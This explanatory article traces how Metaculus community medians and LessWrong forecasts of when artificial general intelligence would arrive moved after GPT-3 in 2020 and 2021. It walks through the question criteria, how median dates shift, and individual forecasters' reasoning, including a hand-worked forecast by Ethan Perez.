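# How Metaculus and LessWrong forecasts of artificial general intelligence moved in 2020 and 2021

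## What was being forecast in 2020, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Nobody had built one by 2020, and people who had thought about it disagreed widely about when anyone would. According to the background text of the Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, half of the AI researchers in one survey saw a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later.

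In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a program that writes text, and public forecasts of AGI moved in the following months. The records of what people expected at the time are two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, several threads on the internet forum LessWrong, and dated statements by individual researchers. All of these records are small, and the first Metaculus question began with about 20 forecasters, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

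A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Some forecasters prefer to predict when transformative AI will arrive. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this term was originally defined by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The post also notes that AGI has no agreed operational definition, so anyone who forecasts it has to choose one.

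### GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model, which means it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced it on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and put the examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text it was to continue. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat all earlier models that answered without reference material, including those other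 teams had trained for the task. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers and write news articles that human readers had trouble telling from real ones. It did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension sets.

The GPT-3 result most relevant to forecasts of AGI is that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size. Brown and colleagues found this by comparing GPT-3 with seven smaller models they had trained, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. If the pattern held, bigger models would keep improving without any new ideas. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3 and its successors, participants thought it remarkable that such abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. Several expected the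 trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size. Much of the forecasters' task was deciding how far to trust that extrapolation.

Few outsiders could try GPT-3 at first. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced a commercial interface (an API) that let other people's software send text to GPT-3 models and get a continuation back. Users had to apply to join the private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, a press article from that summer, reported that OpenAI had begun letting in selected applicants only the week before it was published, and that social media had quickly filled with enthusiasm. Someone who changed a forecast in June 2020 had therefore probably read the paper or heard about it without having used the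 model.

### Metaculus and the median date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which opened to the public in 2015 according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*. Anyone can sign up and forecast.

On a question about a date, each user enters a probability distribution. According to Metaculus's guide for forecasters, the user drags a slider to move and reshape a bell curve over the range of possible dates. A user with two scenarios in mind, such as an early breakthrough and slow progress, can add a second curve and set the weight of each. Some ranges have an open end, so users can put probability beyond it. The range on the first AGI question ends at 2200, and any probability after that covers both a later arrival and no arrival at all.

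Metaculus then combines the distributions into a "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The site shows the dates at which the combined forecast reaches 25%, 50% and 75% probability.

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and scores them once the outcome is known. Users stake no money, unlike on a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. When a question may stay open for decades, it is unclear how much a score that far off encourages careful forecasting.

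The middle of the three dates is the median, the date by which a forecast gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. People usually quote this date, but it can change in odd ways. For example, an invented forecaster might revise a timeline as follows.

| When AGI arrives | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 25% | 25% |
| 2035 to 2044 | 20% | 25% |
| 2045 to 2064 | 10% | 5% |
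| 2065 to 2079 | 20% | 20% |
| 2080 or later, or never | 25% | 25% |
| Median date | start of 2055 | start of 2045 |

The first forecast puts 45% of the probability before the start of 2045 and 55% before the start of 2065. If the 10% between those dates is spread evenly, the median is the start of 2055. The forecaster then moves five percentage points into the decade from 2035 to 2044, which brings the total to 50% at the start of 2045. The median is now ten years earlier, although 95% of the probability has not moved and the 25% and 75% dates are still 2035 and 2080.

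A median jumps like this when a forecaster thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive in the years around it. The median can also stay the same when the forecaster's views change. Someone might double their probability of AGI within ten years by taking the extra probability from later years that still fall before the median, which would leave the median unchanged.

### LessWrong

LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is a forum for people who want to reason better. It grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. By its own account, many of its members became convinced years ago that AI would matter enormously to the future of humanity, and the team that runs the site works mainly in the hope of making powerful AI turn out well. The forum has long hosted discussion of AI safety and is linked to the Alignment Forum, a companion site for AI safety research. Its forecasters are therefore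 people who already took AGI seriously, not a representative sample of AI researchers, let alone of the public.

In late August 2020, a LessWrong post, *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), invited readers to share their timelines for human-level AGI. Readers drew these as probability distributions in Elicit, a tool made by the non-profit Ought. The thread had no scoring and no rule for deciding when AGI had arrived.

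The LessWrong contributors did not agree on which event they were forecasting. One counted only an agent-like system that could plan towards a goal and carry out the plan, so a world in which separate AI services did most useful work would not have AGI by his or her definition. Another found AGI too unclear to forecast and gave a timeline for transformative AI, which he dated roughly to when the model finished training, not to when it affected the economy. A third forecast the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and a fourth used a definition from Metaculus. Two people with the same expectations about the technology could easily have posted dates years apart.

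### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus set its definitions in advance, with a different one for each of two questions. The weak-AGI question (number 3479) concerns the first "weakly general" AI system, though its original title referred to the first AGI. The general-AI question (number 5121) concerns the first general AI system and sets harder tests. Each requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria.

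| | Weak-AGI question | General-AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
| Human standard | Tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete | Tasks that at least some humans can complete |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
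| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics or programming | Score at the 75th percentile of students on the full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with one answer per problem |
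| Acting in a world | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind, with a silver award for a program that could pass for human in text alone. In an "adversarial" test, the judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. Winograd schemas are sentences containing a pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense, such as "it" in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The game *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for software because a player must do many things right before getting any reward.

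The opening dates come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The general-AI criteria in the table come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus question. The copy specifies a "circa-2021" model kit, so its wording is almost certainly not what forecasters saw in August 2020, and details such as the thresholds may have been different then.

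Either question can resolve when someone demonstrates a qualifying system, or when developers credibly state that their existing system meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote. The date that counts is when the system and its abilities first became public. The system must also be "unified", so a bundle of specialised programs would not qualify. For instance, it should be able to explain its own reasoning on an exam problem.

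The weak-AGI question set a modest bar, even by the standards of 2020. Metaculus described it as arguably somewhat lower than the bar in a separate question about machines reaching parity with humans. A system could pass all four tests and have little effect on the economy, so a date from this question is not interchangeable with a date for transformative AI.

GPT-3 also gave direct evidence about only some of the criteria. It worked with text, so that evidence covered conversation and Winograd schemas, but not reading an exam from images, playing a video game or assembling a model car. A forecaster who moved to an earlier date because of GPT-3 had to believe that progress in text would carry over to those other tasks, or that they were easier than the text tasks.

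### From January 2020 to December 2021

The weak-AGI question opened about nineteen weeks before the GPT-3 paper came out. Forecasts from those weeks are the only ones on either question that can show what Metaculus users expected beforehand. The general-AI question opened twelve weeks after the paper, so even its first median came from people who could have known about GPT-3.

Metaculus had other AI questions by then. One, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), opened on 3 May 2020, but it is a yes-or-no question with a single deadline, so it gives no median date.

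The main events of the two years, in order:

- 18 January 2020: Metaculus opens the weak-AGI question.
- 13 February 2020: Microsoft presents Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters.
- 28 May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI announces its API and starts the private beta.
- Late August 2020: the timelines thread opens on LessWrong.
- 23 August 2020: Metaculus opens the general-AI question.
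- 22 September 2020: OpenAI (2020) announces that it will license GPT-3 to Microsoft.
- 10 August 2021: OpenAI (2021) releases an improved version of Codex, which turns plain-language instructions into computer code, in private beta.

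## How far did the Metaculus medians move, and did the change last?

When Metaculus opened the weak-AGI question in January 2020, the median was around 2050. It fell to 2032 by August 2020, then rose to 2047 by October 2021, reversing 15 years of the roughly 18-year drop.

People read these numbers off Metaculus's records, mostly long afterwards. The reading for early 2020 is the least reliable, and the size of the fall depends on it.

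### The weak-AGI question

A 2023 article in The Decoder gave 2050 as the prediction for early 2020, next to a screenshot of Metaculus's chart with a line that starts at about that year. The figure must refer to the weak-AGI question, since it was the only one that existed in early 2020. The year is approximate, because the article also described the then-current median of January 2026 as about 25 years earlier than the first one, which would put the start at 2051. With only about 20 forecasters at the beginning, a few newcomers could have shifted the median by several years.

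Leong (2022) pointed out in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 April 2022, that the median had just dropped six years, to 2036. Greg Colbourn replied that it had been even lower, at 2032, in August 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, gave 2032 for November 2020. Neither commenter gave a source, though the numbers presumably came from the chart on the question page. They almost certainly meant the weak-AGI question, because Ryan Carey described the criteria in the same discussion as four tasks "already almost solved", which hardly fits a requirement that a robot assemble a model Ferrari.

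Only one of the exact values comes from a source written at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, a blog post of 8 February 2021, gave a median of 2036 for the "first AGI" and summarised the criteria of the weak-AGI question. The post later says forecasters expect AGI in the "2035 - 2040 range", which loosely restates the same median.

| When | Median | Years away | Move since previous reading | Who read it, and when |
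|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 30 | | The Decoder, 2023 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | 18 years earlier | Greg Colbourn, April 2022 |
| November 2020 | 2032 | 12 | None | AllAmericanBreakfast, April 2022 |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 15 | 4 years later | Astral Codex Ten, same day |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | 11 years later | Greg Colbourn, April 2022 |
| Early 2022 | About 2042 | 20 | 5 years earlier | Leong, April 2022; The Decoder, 2023 |

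The "years away" column subtracts the year of the reading from the median.

The middle rows support one another. Three people, one of them writing in February 2021 without knowing what came next, gave values that rise steadily from 2032 to 2036 to 2047. A copying mistake by any one of them would probably have broken the pattern. However, they all relied on the same Metaculus data, so their agreement doesn't show whether the community prediction was a good summary of what users thought.

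Colbourn picked out a low point and a high point, so the difference between his two values is the largest swing in the series, and either value could have been short-lived. The low probably wasn't, since AllAmericanBreakfast found the same median year three months later. No second reading confirms the high of 2047, but The Decoder and Leong both gave a fairly close median of about 2042 some months afterwards.

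The last value, October 2042, most likely dates from early 2022. The Decoder wrote that this had been the median "about a year ago", in an article about the claim by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 gave a glimpse of AGI. A copy of the article appeared on another website on 18 July 2023, so the original dates from the spring or early summer of that year. By the same time in 2022, according to Leong, the median had already dropped to 2036. October 2042 therefore fits the months just before his post, and it matches his statement that 2036 was six years earlier than the previous estimate.

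By October 2021, three years of the 18-year drop remained. The median fell sharply during 2020, but its net change from the start of 2020 to the end of 2021 was small, from about 2050 to somewhere in the 2040s. The Decoder's summary, that the community brought the date forward by 25 years between 2020 and 2023, is correct about the end points but leaves out the fall and rebound between them.

### How fast did the median fall?

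The median fell to 2032 sometime between 18 January and the end of August 2020, and none of the people who gave values for 2020 gave one for the months in between. The GPT-3 paper came out more than halfway through that period.

The median could therefore have fallen in several ways. It might have stayed near 2050 until the end of May and then dropped 18 years in three months. It might have started to fall in February or March, when so few people were forecasting that each new forecast had a large effect, and GPT-3 might have added only the last part of the drop. Or most of the drop might have come in July and August, after people with access to the API had begun to share what GPT-3 wrote. GPT-3 was by far the biggest AI news of those months, and the timing is compatible with it being the main cause, but the dated values are not enough to separate its effect from whatever was already happening.

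If the median fell evenly from the day the question opened to the end of August 2020, it dropped by about 2.4 years per month, and any uneven fall would have included a faster stretch. Even at that steady pace, it fell faster than it rose from November 2020 to October 2021, when the increase averaged about 1.4 years per month.

On 15 July 2020 a new question opened on Metaculus, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), which asked users to predict what other forecasters would be saying about AGI two years later. It must refer to the weak-AGI question, because it borrowed the phrase "developed and demonstrated" from that question's text and the general-AI question did not exist yet. Its existence suggests that by mid-July somebody thought the forecast was likely to move, or at least worth watching. It does not help to date the fall, because the median it now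 displays, May 2035, is almost certainly the median when the question closed in April 2022. The eventual answer was June 2030, about five years earlier than users had forecast.

The second piece of evidence is a comment in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, a LessWrong thread from late August 2020. The commenter estimated that if existing machine-learning methods were enough for AGI, there might be an even chance of its arriving between 2028 and 2045, and added that this was closer to the Metaculus community prediction than their own, much more spread-out forecast was. The comment shows that a regular reader thought of the Metaculus date as early, which fits 2032 much better than 2050, though it gives no Metaculus median.

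### How much did opinion have to change?

A median can move 11 or 18 years because of a fairly small change in probabilities, as the invented forecaster in the previous section showed. The size of the change can be estimated for February 2021 because Astral Codex Ten recorded the spread of the weak-AGI forecast as well as its median. The combined forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2059. About 10% of the probability lay within the next few years, and another 10% more than a century away.

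Over the two years, every median in the table above, from 2032 to 2050, fell between 2029 and 2059. In February 2021, forecasters gave that range only an even chance of containing the right date, so a median of 2047 would not have shocked anyone who took their uncertainty seriously.

The rise in the median from 2036 to 2047 also means that the forecast chance of AGI by 2047 fell, from probably between 62% and 75% in February 2021 to 50% in October. In February, forecasters put the chance at 50% by 2036 and placed another 25% between 2036 and 2059. Spread evenly over those 23 years, that 25% would put about 12% in the 11 years up to 2047. The true share was probably higher, because the forecast gave later years less probability, but it had to be less than 25%.

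Expressed as odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), this was a fall from somewhere between 1.6 and 3 down to 1. Astral Codex Ten described another Metaculus question, which asked whether the odds of human-machine parity by 2040 would triple within a month. A jump of that size, such as from 60% to 81.8%, would suggest that a surprise had changed many minds at once. The drift of 2021 changed the odds by less than a factor of three, in the other direction, and took eight months. It looks like a gradual loss of confidence rather than a reaction to one event.

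The same calculation is not possible for the 2020 drop, because The Decoder gave only a median for the start of the year. The drop may have come from a similarly modest shift in probability, or the early forecasters may have firmly expected AGI in the 2050s and then changed their minds.

### The general-AI question

The general-AI question has no baseline from before GPT-3, but it can show whether the rise of 2021 was peculiar to the weak-AGI question.

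The main evidence is a plot on LessWrong in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), which had comments on the Effective Altruism Forum by 25 March 2023. The plot, made with code by Rylan Schaeffer, shows the general-AI predictions over time. The horizontal axis gives the date of each prediction, and the vertical axis gives the year in which forecasters then expected AGI.

The post fitted a straight line through the points and found that the predicted year had come forward by 5.5 years for every year that passed. It then extended the line to 9 October 2025, when the predicted date and the calendar date would coincide. That result was sensitive to the data used. An earlier download of the same data had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and a crossing a few months sooner. When someone in the discussion used only the predictions from 2022 onwards, the slope became 16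 years per year and the crossing moved to 31 October 2023.

The straight line had hidden the difference between those two slopes. One commenter saw a "striking inverted V-shape" in the points, with the predicted year moving later throughout 2021, turning around in about December, and then dropping steeply through 2022 and into 2023. A line fitted to the whole period slopes downwards through 2021, when, if the commenter is right, the predicted year was getting later.

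Other participants accepted parts of this but disputed the turning point. One described predictions that rose slowly until a very steep change in early 2022, then stayed flat or slowly fell. Another thought the data too noisy to date the break to a particular month, and noted that some predictions from early 2022 were for later years than those from late 2021. Nobody in the discussion denied that the predictions rose during 2021. The participants disagreed about whether the rise ended in December or some weeks later, and the data are scattered enough that both views are reasonable.

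The graph shows which way the median moved in 2021 but doesn't give a reliable figure. The nearest dated value comes from The Decoder, which reports a general-AI median of mid-2057 a year before its article. If that figure dates from the same weeks as The Decoder's October 2042 median for the weak-AGI question, the two medians were about 15 years apart in early 2022. That gap is plausible because the general-AI question adds a harder Turing test and a robot. The general-AI median then fell steeply. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post that compares the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament with other predictions, gives it as 2040 on 31 October 2022.

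Forecasts on both questions moved later during 2021, although their criteria differ considerably. This makes it less likely that the rise came from something specific to one set of criteria, such as changed opinions about *Montezuma's Revenge*. The evidence is weaker than two independent measurements would be, because many people probably forecast on both questions and the same mood would have influenced both forecasts.

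### Why did the forecasts drift later in 2021?

In April 2022, the commenter AllAmericanBreakfast argued that anyone who takes the Metaculus median seriously when it falls also has to explain why forecasters had longer timelines then than a year and a half earlier, even though AI had not gone backwards in the meantime.

Greg Colbourn asked whether the median had risen because there was no announcement of GPT-4. He also asked whether it might then have fallen because forecasters saw PaLM, a very large language model that Google presented in April 2022, as the equivalent of GPT-4.

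OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to a model more than a hundred times larger in a little over a year, and some people in the summer of 2020 expected the next step to come just as quickly. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, one contributor argued that extending the existing trends would produce a GPT-5 within three years, a thousand times larger and close to human level at almost every task involving text. Each month without a GPT-4 was weak evidence against that expectation, and by October 2021 there had been 16 such months. In that time OpenAI announced a commercial interface, a licence for Microsoft and a tool for writing code.

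The only evidence for the idea is timing. Colbourn did not point to any forecaster who gave the absence of GPT-4 as a reason, and a slow rise over a year fits almost any explanation based on gradual disappointment.

Other people's memories of 2021 also count against this explanation. The commenter who saw the inverted V remembered a year of research that confirmed the case for scaling, the idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting better, and so found the drift hard to understand. A participant in the LessWrong thread, writing some time after the original discussion, guessed that the number of publicly known large language models had grown from between one and ten in 2020 to between ten and a hundred in 2021, with new ones from China, Korea, Microsoft and DeepMind. These are rough personal impressions, but if they are even approximately right, forecasters who were waiting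 for evidence about large models had plenty of it. For the explanation to hold, the name GPT-4 would have had to matter more to them than the research did.

The second half of Colbourn's suggestion fits better, but only in part. The weak-AGI median did drop in April 2022, and Leong also attributed the drop to recent papers. But the median had already fallen from 2047 to about 2042 by then, and that earlier decline needs another explanation. The commenter on the inverted V had the same problem with the general-AI question. A turning point in February 2022 or later could have been a response to PaLM or to one of several other strong results from that spring, but December 2021 was too early for any of them. Someone replied that the cause might be chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which was starting to attract attention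 at about that time. This is also a guess, and it depends on a turning point that the data may be too noisy to locate.

The forecasts of late 2020 may instead have been too early, and the rise of 2021 a correction. When the Metaculus median was at its lowest known value, one contributor to the August 2020 thread wrote that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that existing methods lacked key insights into general intelligence. The median fell quickly after a striking demonstration, then slowly returned most of the way to its old level, as one would expect if many forecasters gradually came to agree with that opinion. But the comment is one person's impression of other people's forecasts, made more than a year before the rise was complete. Statements by Metaculus users in 2021 that they were moving their dates later because they had overreacted would be stronger evidence.

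The correction theory also doesn't fit the question's criteria well. The weak-AGI question required a system that could pass four fairly modest tests, which Ryan Carey considered nearly solved by April 2022. A median in the 2040s is very late for tests that close to being solved. Either forecasters in 2021 saw a serious obstacle to passing at least one of the tests or to combining all four in a single system, or some of them were forecasting a grander idea of AGI than the one the question described. If they had a grander idea in mind, the 2021 rise would have more to do with how people felt about AI in general than with progress on the tests.

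The medians may also have moved between August 2020 and October 2021 only because different people were forecasting, and not because anyone lost confidence. The medians alone are not enough to rule this out.

### Was AGI "50 years away" in 2020?

Claims that the Metaculus median for AGI has moved decades closer since 2020 have become common in recent years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that the forecast had dropped "from a median of 50 years away as recently as 2020" to 2031 in December 2024. TechBullion (2026) converted the 50 years into a calendar date and reported that the community's forecast had moved from 2070 to 2033 in under six years.

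The claim is wrong for the weak-AGI question. The median forecast was about 30 years away in early 2020 and 12 years away in August and November. At its later high point in October 2021, it was 26 years away, still less than in early 2020.

80,000 Hours evidently meant the general-AI question, since its review complains that the definition includes robotics. The claim is harder to check for this question because none of the 2020 values above has both a named source and a precise date. The available evidence makes a median of 2070 doubtful. If the forecasts rose throughout 2021 and the median was about mid-2057 in early 2022, then at the start of 2021 it was probably earlier than 2057, or less than 37 years away. A median of 2070 at some point in 2020 would have had to fall by well over a decade in the last months of that year, then start rising again. That could have happened in the first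 weeks after the question opened, but few people had forecast by then, so a value from those weeks would be a poor summary of what Metaculus users believed in 2020.

The review's 50-year figure may be a mean. The text calls it a median, but the caption to the graph says that the *mean* estimate fell from 50 years to five in four years. The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability, so a small chance of a very late date can make it much later. This has little effect on the median, which would be the same whether the last 10% of the probability lay in 2100 or in 2190.

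The February 2021 forecast on the weak-AGI question shows the size of the effect. The table below uses the shares that Astral Codex Ten recorded. "A few years" is taken to mean before 2024, and each share is placed in the middle of its period. The table stops at 2200, where the question's range ends.

| Period | Probability | Middle of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | 10% | mid-2022 |
| 2024 to 2028 | 15% | mid-2026 |
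| 2029 to 2035 | 25% | mid-2032 |
| 2036 to 2058 | 25% | mid-2047 |
| 2059 to 2120 | 15% | start of 2090 |
| 2121 to 2200 | 10% | about 2160 |

The weighted average of these dates is roughly 2056, about 35 years away, while the median for the same question on the same day was 15 years away. The exact mean depends on how the probability on late dates is spread, but no reasonable spread would bring it down to the median.

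A general-AI forecast with a median 30 to 35 years away and a similarly long tail could easily have had a mean 50 years away or more, so the caption may be right and the text wrong. In that case, the sentence that people repeat mislabels a real number from the Metaculus data and makes the early forecasts look much later than the median shown on Metaculus question pages.

Another possible origin is ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), an investment firm's annual report, which charts the expected number of years until general AI and cites Metaculus as its source. Before GPT-3, the figure is 80 years. It then falls to 50, 34, 18 and 8 years, alongside labels for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The firm sells investments in new technology, so a chart in which the expected wait for AI keeps shrinking suits its business, but that alone does not make the numbers wrong.

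The last three match or come close to other readings. Google presented LaMDA 2 in May 2022, and 34 years from then is 2056, close to the mid-2057 that The Decoder reported. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and 18 years from then is 2040, the same as the 31 October median in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and eight years from then is 2031, the same as The Decoder's figure. ARK Invest clearly took these values from the general-AI question.

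The 80-year figure dates from before GPT-3, when the general-AI question did not exist. According to a note on the chart, ARK Invest estimated some of the values from forecasts for a weaker benchmark, presumably the weak-AGI question, and the 80-year figure must be one of these estimates. The weak-AGI median was about 30 years away at the time, so the conversion added about 50 years, and the notes do not explain how. If the 50-year figure refers to the weeks just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, it must also be a converted figure, because the general-AI question opened only in late August. If it is an average over a longer period, it may include actual forecasts on that question. 80,000 Hours does not cite ARK Invest for its figure, and the match between the two may be a coincidence.

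## What did the LessWrong forecasting threads of 2020 record?

In late August 2020, LessWrong users were posting their own timelines while the median on the Metaculus weak-AGI question was 2032. Fourteen of the LessWrong forecasts combine to a median of June 2047. Metaculus published only a pooled result, but most of the LessWrong contributors explained the curves they drew, so their thread shows more clearly how someone got from an opinion about GPT-3 to a date.

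### How the August thread worked

Amanda Ngo of Ought set up the thread with Ben Pace of the LessWrong team and Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI timelines. They got the idea from Alex Irpan, an AI researcher who had just revised a forecast he made in 2015. Irpan now gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070.

In the comments on Irpan's update, someone noticed that these figures put 10% on the next 15 years and 40% on the ten years after that. The chance per year would jump from about 0.7% to 4% in 2035, which implies a strong view of how the next two decades will go. A member of the Elicit team said the oddity was much more obvious on a plot, and another commenter guessed many people would revise their timelines if they saw them plotted. According to Ngo's *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organisers also thought visualising and comparing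 timelines could produce better predictions.

Every answer in the thread had to be a forecast. A contributor opened a page in Elicit, entered a range of dates and gave the probability that AGI would arrive within it. For example, someone who saw a 50% chance of AGI before 2050 would leave the earliest date blank, enter 2050 as the latest and type 50%. The graph ran from 1 January 2021 to 1 January 2100. Any probability after that date included the chance that AGI would never arrive, as on Metaculus. The contributor saved a snapshot and pasted the link into a comment, where other people could lay their own curves over it.

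Elicit, software from the non-profit Ought, drew much of each forecaster's curve. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains that users could leave parts of a distribution unspecified and enter overlapping ranges, inconsistent beliefs, or probabilities that did not add up to 100%. The software showed the resulting curve and other probabilities that followed from it, so that users could adjust what they had entered. *Introducing Elicit*, Ought's post for Metaculus users, described "fitting a curve and filling in the gaps" as work the software would do for forecasters.

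Some contributors left much of their probability unassigned to any scenario. Mark Xu listed three scenarios and gave them 5%, 10% and 50%, a total of 65%. He added that after five more hours of thought he could imagine the 5% being anywhere from 1% to 25%, and the 50% anywhere from 20% to 80%, but his curve did not show this uncertainty.

### The combined forecast

The organisers combined the forecasts into a mixture, which for any date averages the forecasters' probabilities that AGI will have arrived by then. They gave more weight to forecasts in comments with more votes from readers.

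Ngo reported these results for the 14 forecasts:

- median date: 20 June 2047
- most likely date: 2 November 2033
- earliest median of any single forecast: 25 June 2030
- latest median of any single forecast: after 2100

She shared the numbers "mostly for curiosity's sake", because people had interpreted the question in slightly different ways. The software generated the exact days, and they don't show how precise the forecasts were.

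The most likely date, where the curve peaks, is more than 13 years earlier than the median, the date by which half the probability falls. This can happen when a curve has a tall early hump and a long, low tail.

The mixture has that shape. A user who later compared it with another forecast reported that it gave roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2036 and put about a fifth of its probability after 2100.

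| Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2035 | About 30% | 2.0% |
| 2036 to mid-2047 | About 20% | 1.7% |
| Mid-2047 to 2099 | About 30% | 0.6% |
| 2100 or later, or never | About 20% | |

A typical year before 2036 had more than three times the probability of a typical year in the second half of the century, but the years before 2036 together held less than a third of the total. The peak was also broad, with 2.0% a year in one period and 1.7% in the next, so a few more votes for one contributor could have moved it by several years.

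Ngo found that many people had divided the future into scenarios and attached dates to each, and the shape of the forecasts reflects this. Her median start and end dates were 2023 and 2033 for scenarios in which current methods lead to AGI, and 2035 and 2060 for those in which it takes new breakthroughs. Others allowed for AGI after 2100 or never, for instance because humanity decides not to build it, computing power runs out or a catastrophe prevents it.

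These scenarios leave the years from 2060 to 2100 almost empty. In his second forecast, Pace put 20% on the next 15 years, 55% on 2035 to 2070 and 15% after 2100, and said the other 10% was there "to fill out 2070 to 2100". Readers can infer little about a forecaster's expectations from the late part of such a curve, but it still affects the median.

### Ethan Perez's forecast, worked by hand

Ethan Perez, a language model researcher, explained his forecast in enough detail that readers can recalculate it. He gave a 25% chance to "prosaic AGI", meaning that developers reach AGI by enlarging and combining existing techniques, and a 75% chance that they need fundamental breakthroughs. He got the 25% by splitting the prosaic route into three stages.

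| Stage | Chance it works | Time needed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with human-level language ability | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Adding vision | 2/3 | 2 to 6 more years | 4 years |
| Adding the ability to act in the world | 1/2 | 0 to 6 more years | 2 years |
| All three | 1/4 | 3.5 to 16.5 years | 8.5 years |

The last row multiplies the chances and adds the times. Multiplying is valid if each figure is the chance that a stage works once the earlier ones have. Counted from August 2020, the total times give dates from early 2024 to early 2037, with a middle value in early 2029. These match the dates Perez gave for prosaic AGI. The range is wide because reaching either end requires all three stages to go as fast, or as slowly, as he thought likely.

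For the language stage, Perez thought a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 was feasible, but that going further would run into limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Modelling tricks might have the same effect as another 100-fold increase in size. He was fairly confident about vision because researchers already had several ways to combine language models with image models. One of these, ViLBERT, came out ten months after the language model BERT. For action, he hoped that a strong model could follow instructions as GPT-3 did, without much extra training.

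When a commenter called the sharp early peak in his curve suspicious, Perez replied that if existing methods could produce AGI, he expected it to arrive in a fairly small window, from 2024 to 2037. After that, developers would probably have reached the limits of scaling or hit a basic technical problem.

He treated breakthroughs as unpredictable and spread 60% evenly over the years up to 2100. He put the remaining 15% after 2100, split equally between not finding the right insights by then, finding them but lacking the computing power, and a general allowance for delays, unknowns and the doubts of leading AI researchers.

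The median follows in three steps:

1. Spreading 60% over the 79 years from the start of 2021 to the start of 2100 gives 0.76 percentage points per year.
2. By early 2037, the prosaic case has contributed all of its 25 points and the even spread about 12, for a total of 37%.
3. The other 13 points accumulate at 0.76 per year, which takes about 17 years.

The median is therefore near the start of 2054.

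The curve Perez posted had a median of 2046. In the comments on *Reflections*, he explained that its tail had an "unintentional decay" caused by Elicit's smoothing. He had meant the tail to be flat, but the smoothing made it slope down towards 2100, which moved probability from late years to earlier ones. His stated beliefs implied about a 44% chance of AGI by the start of 2046, while the posted curve gave about 50%. This six-point difference made the median eight years earlier.

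A member of the Ought team then offered Perez another version, which kept his 25% and 15% but replaced the flat 60% with the forecast of a user called datscilly, which declines over time. The median became 2040. Perez thought this version was closer to what he believed after reading the other forecasts, but he worried that it counted some scenarios twice, since datscilly's forecast covered every route to AGI, including the prosaic one to which Perez had already given 25%.

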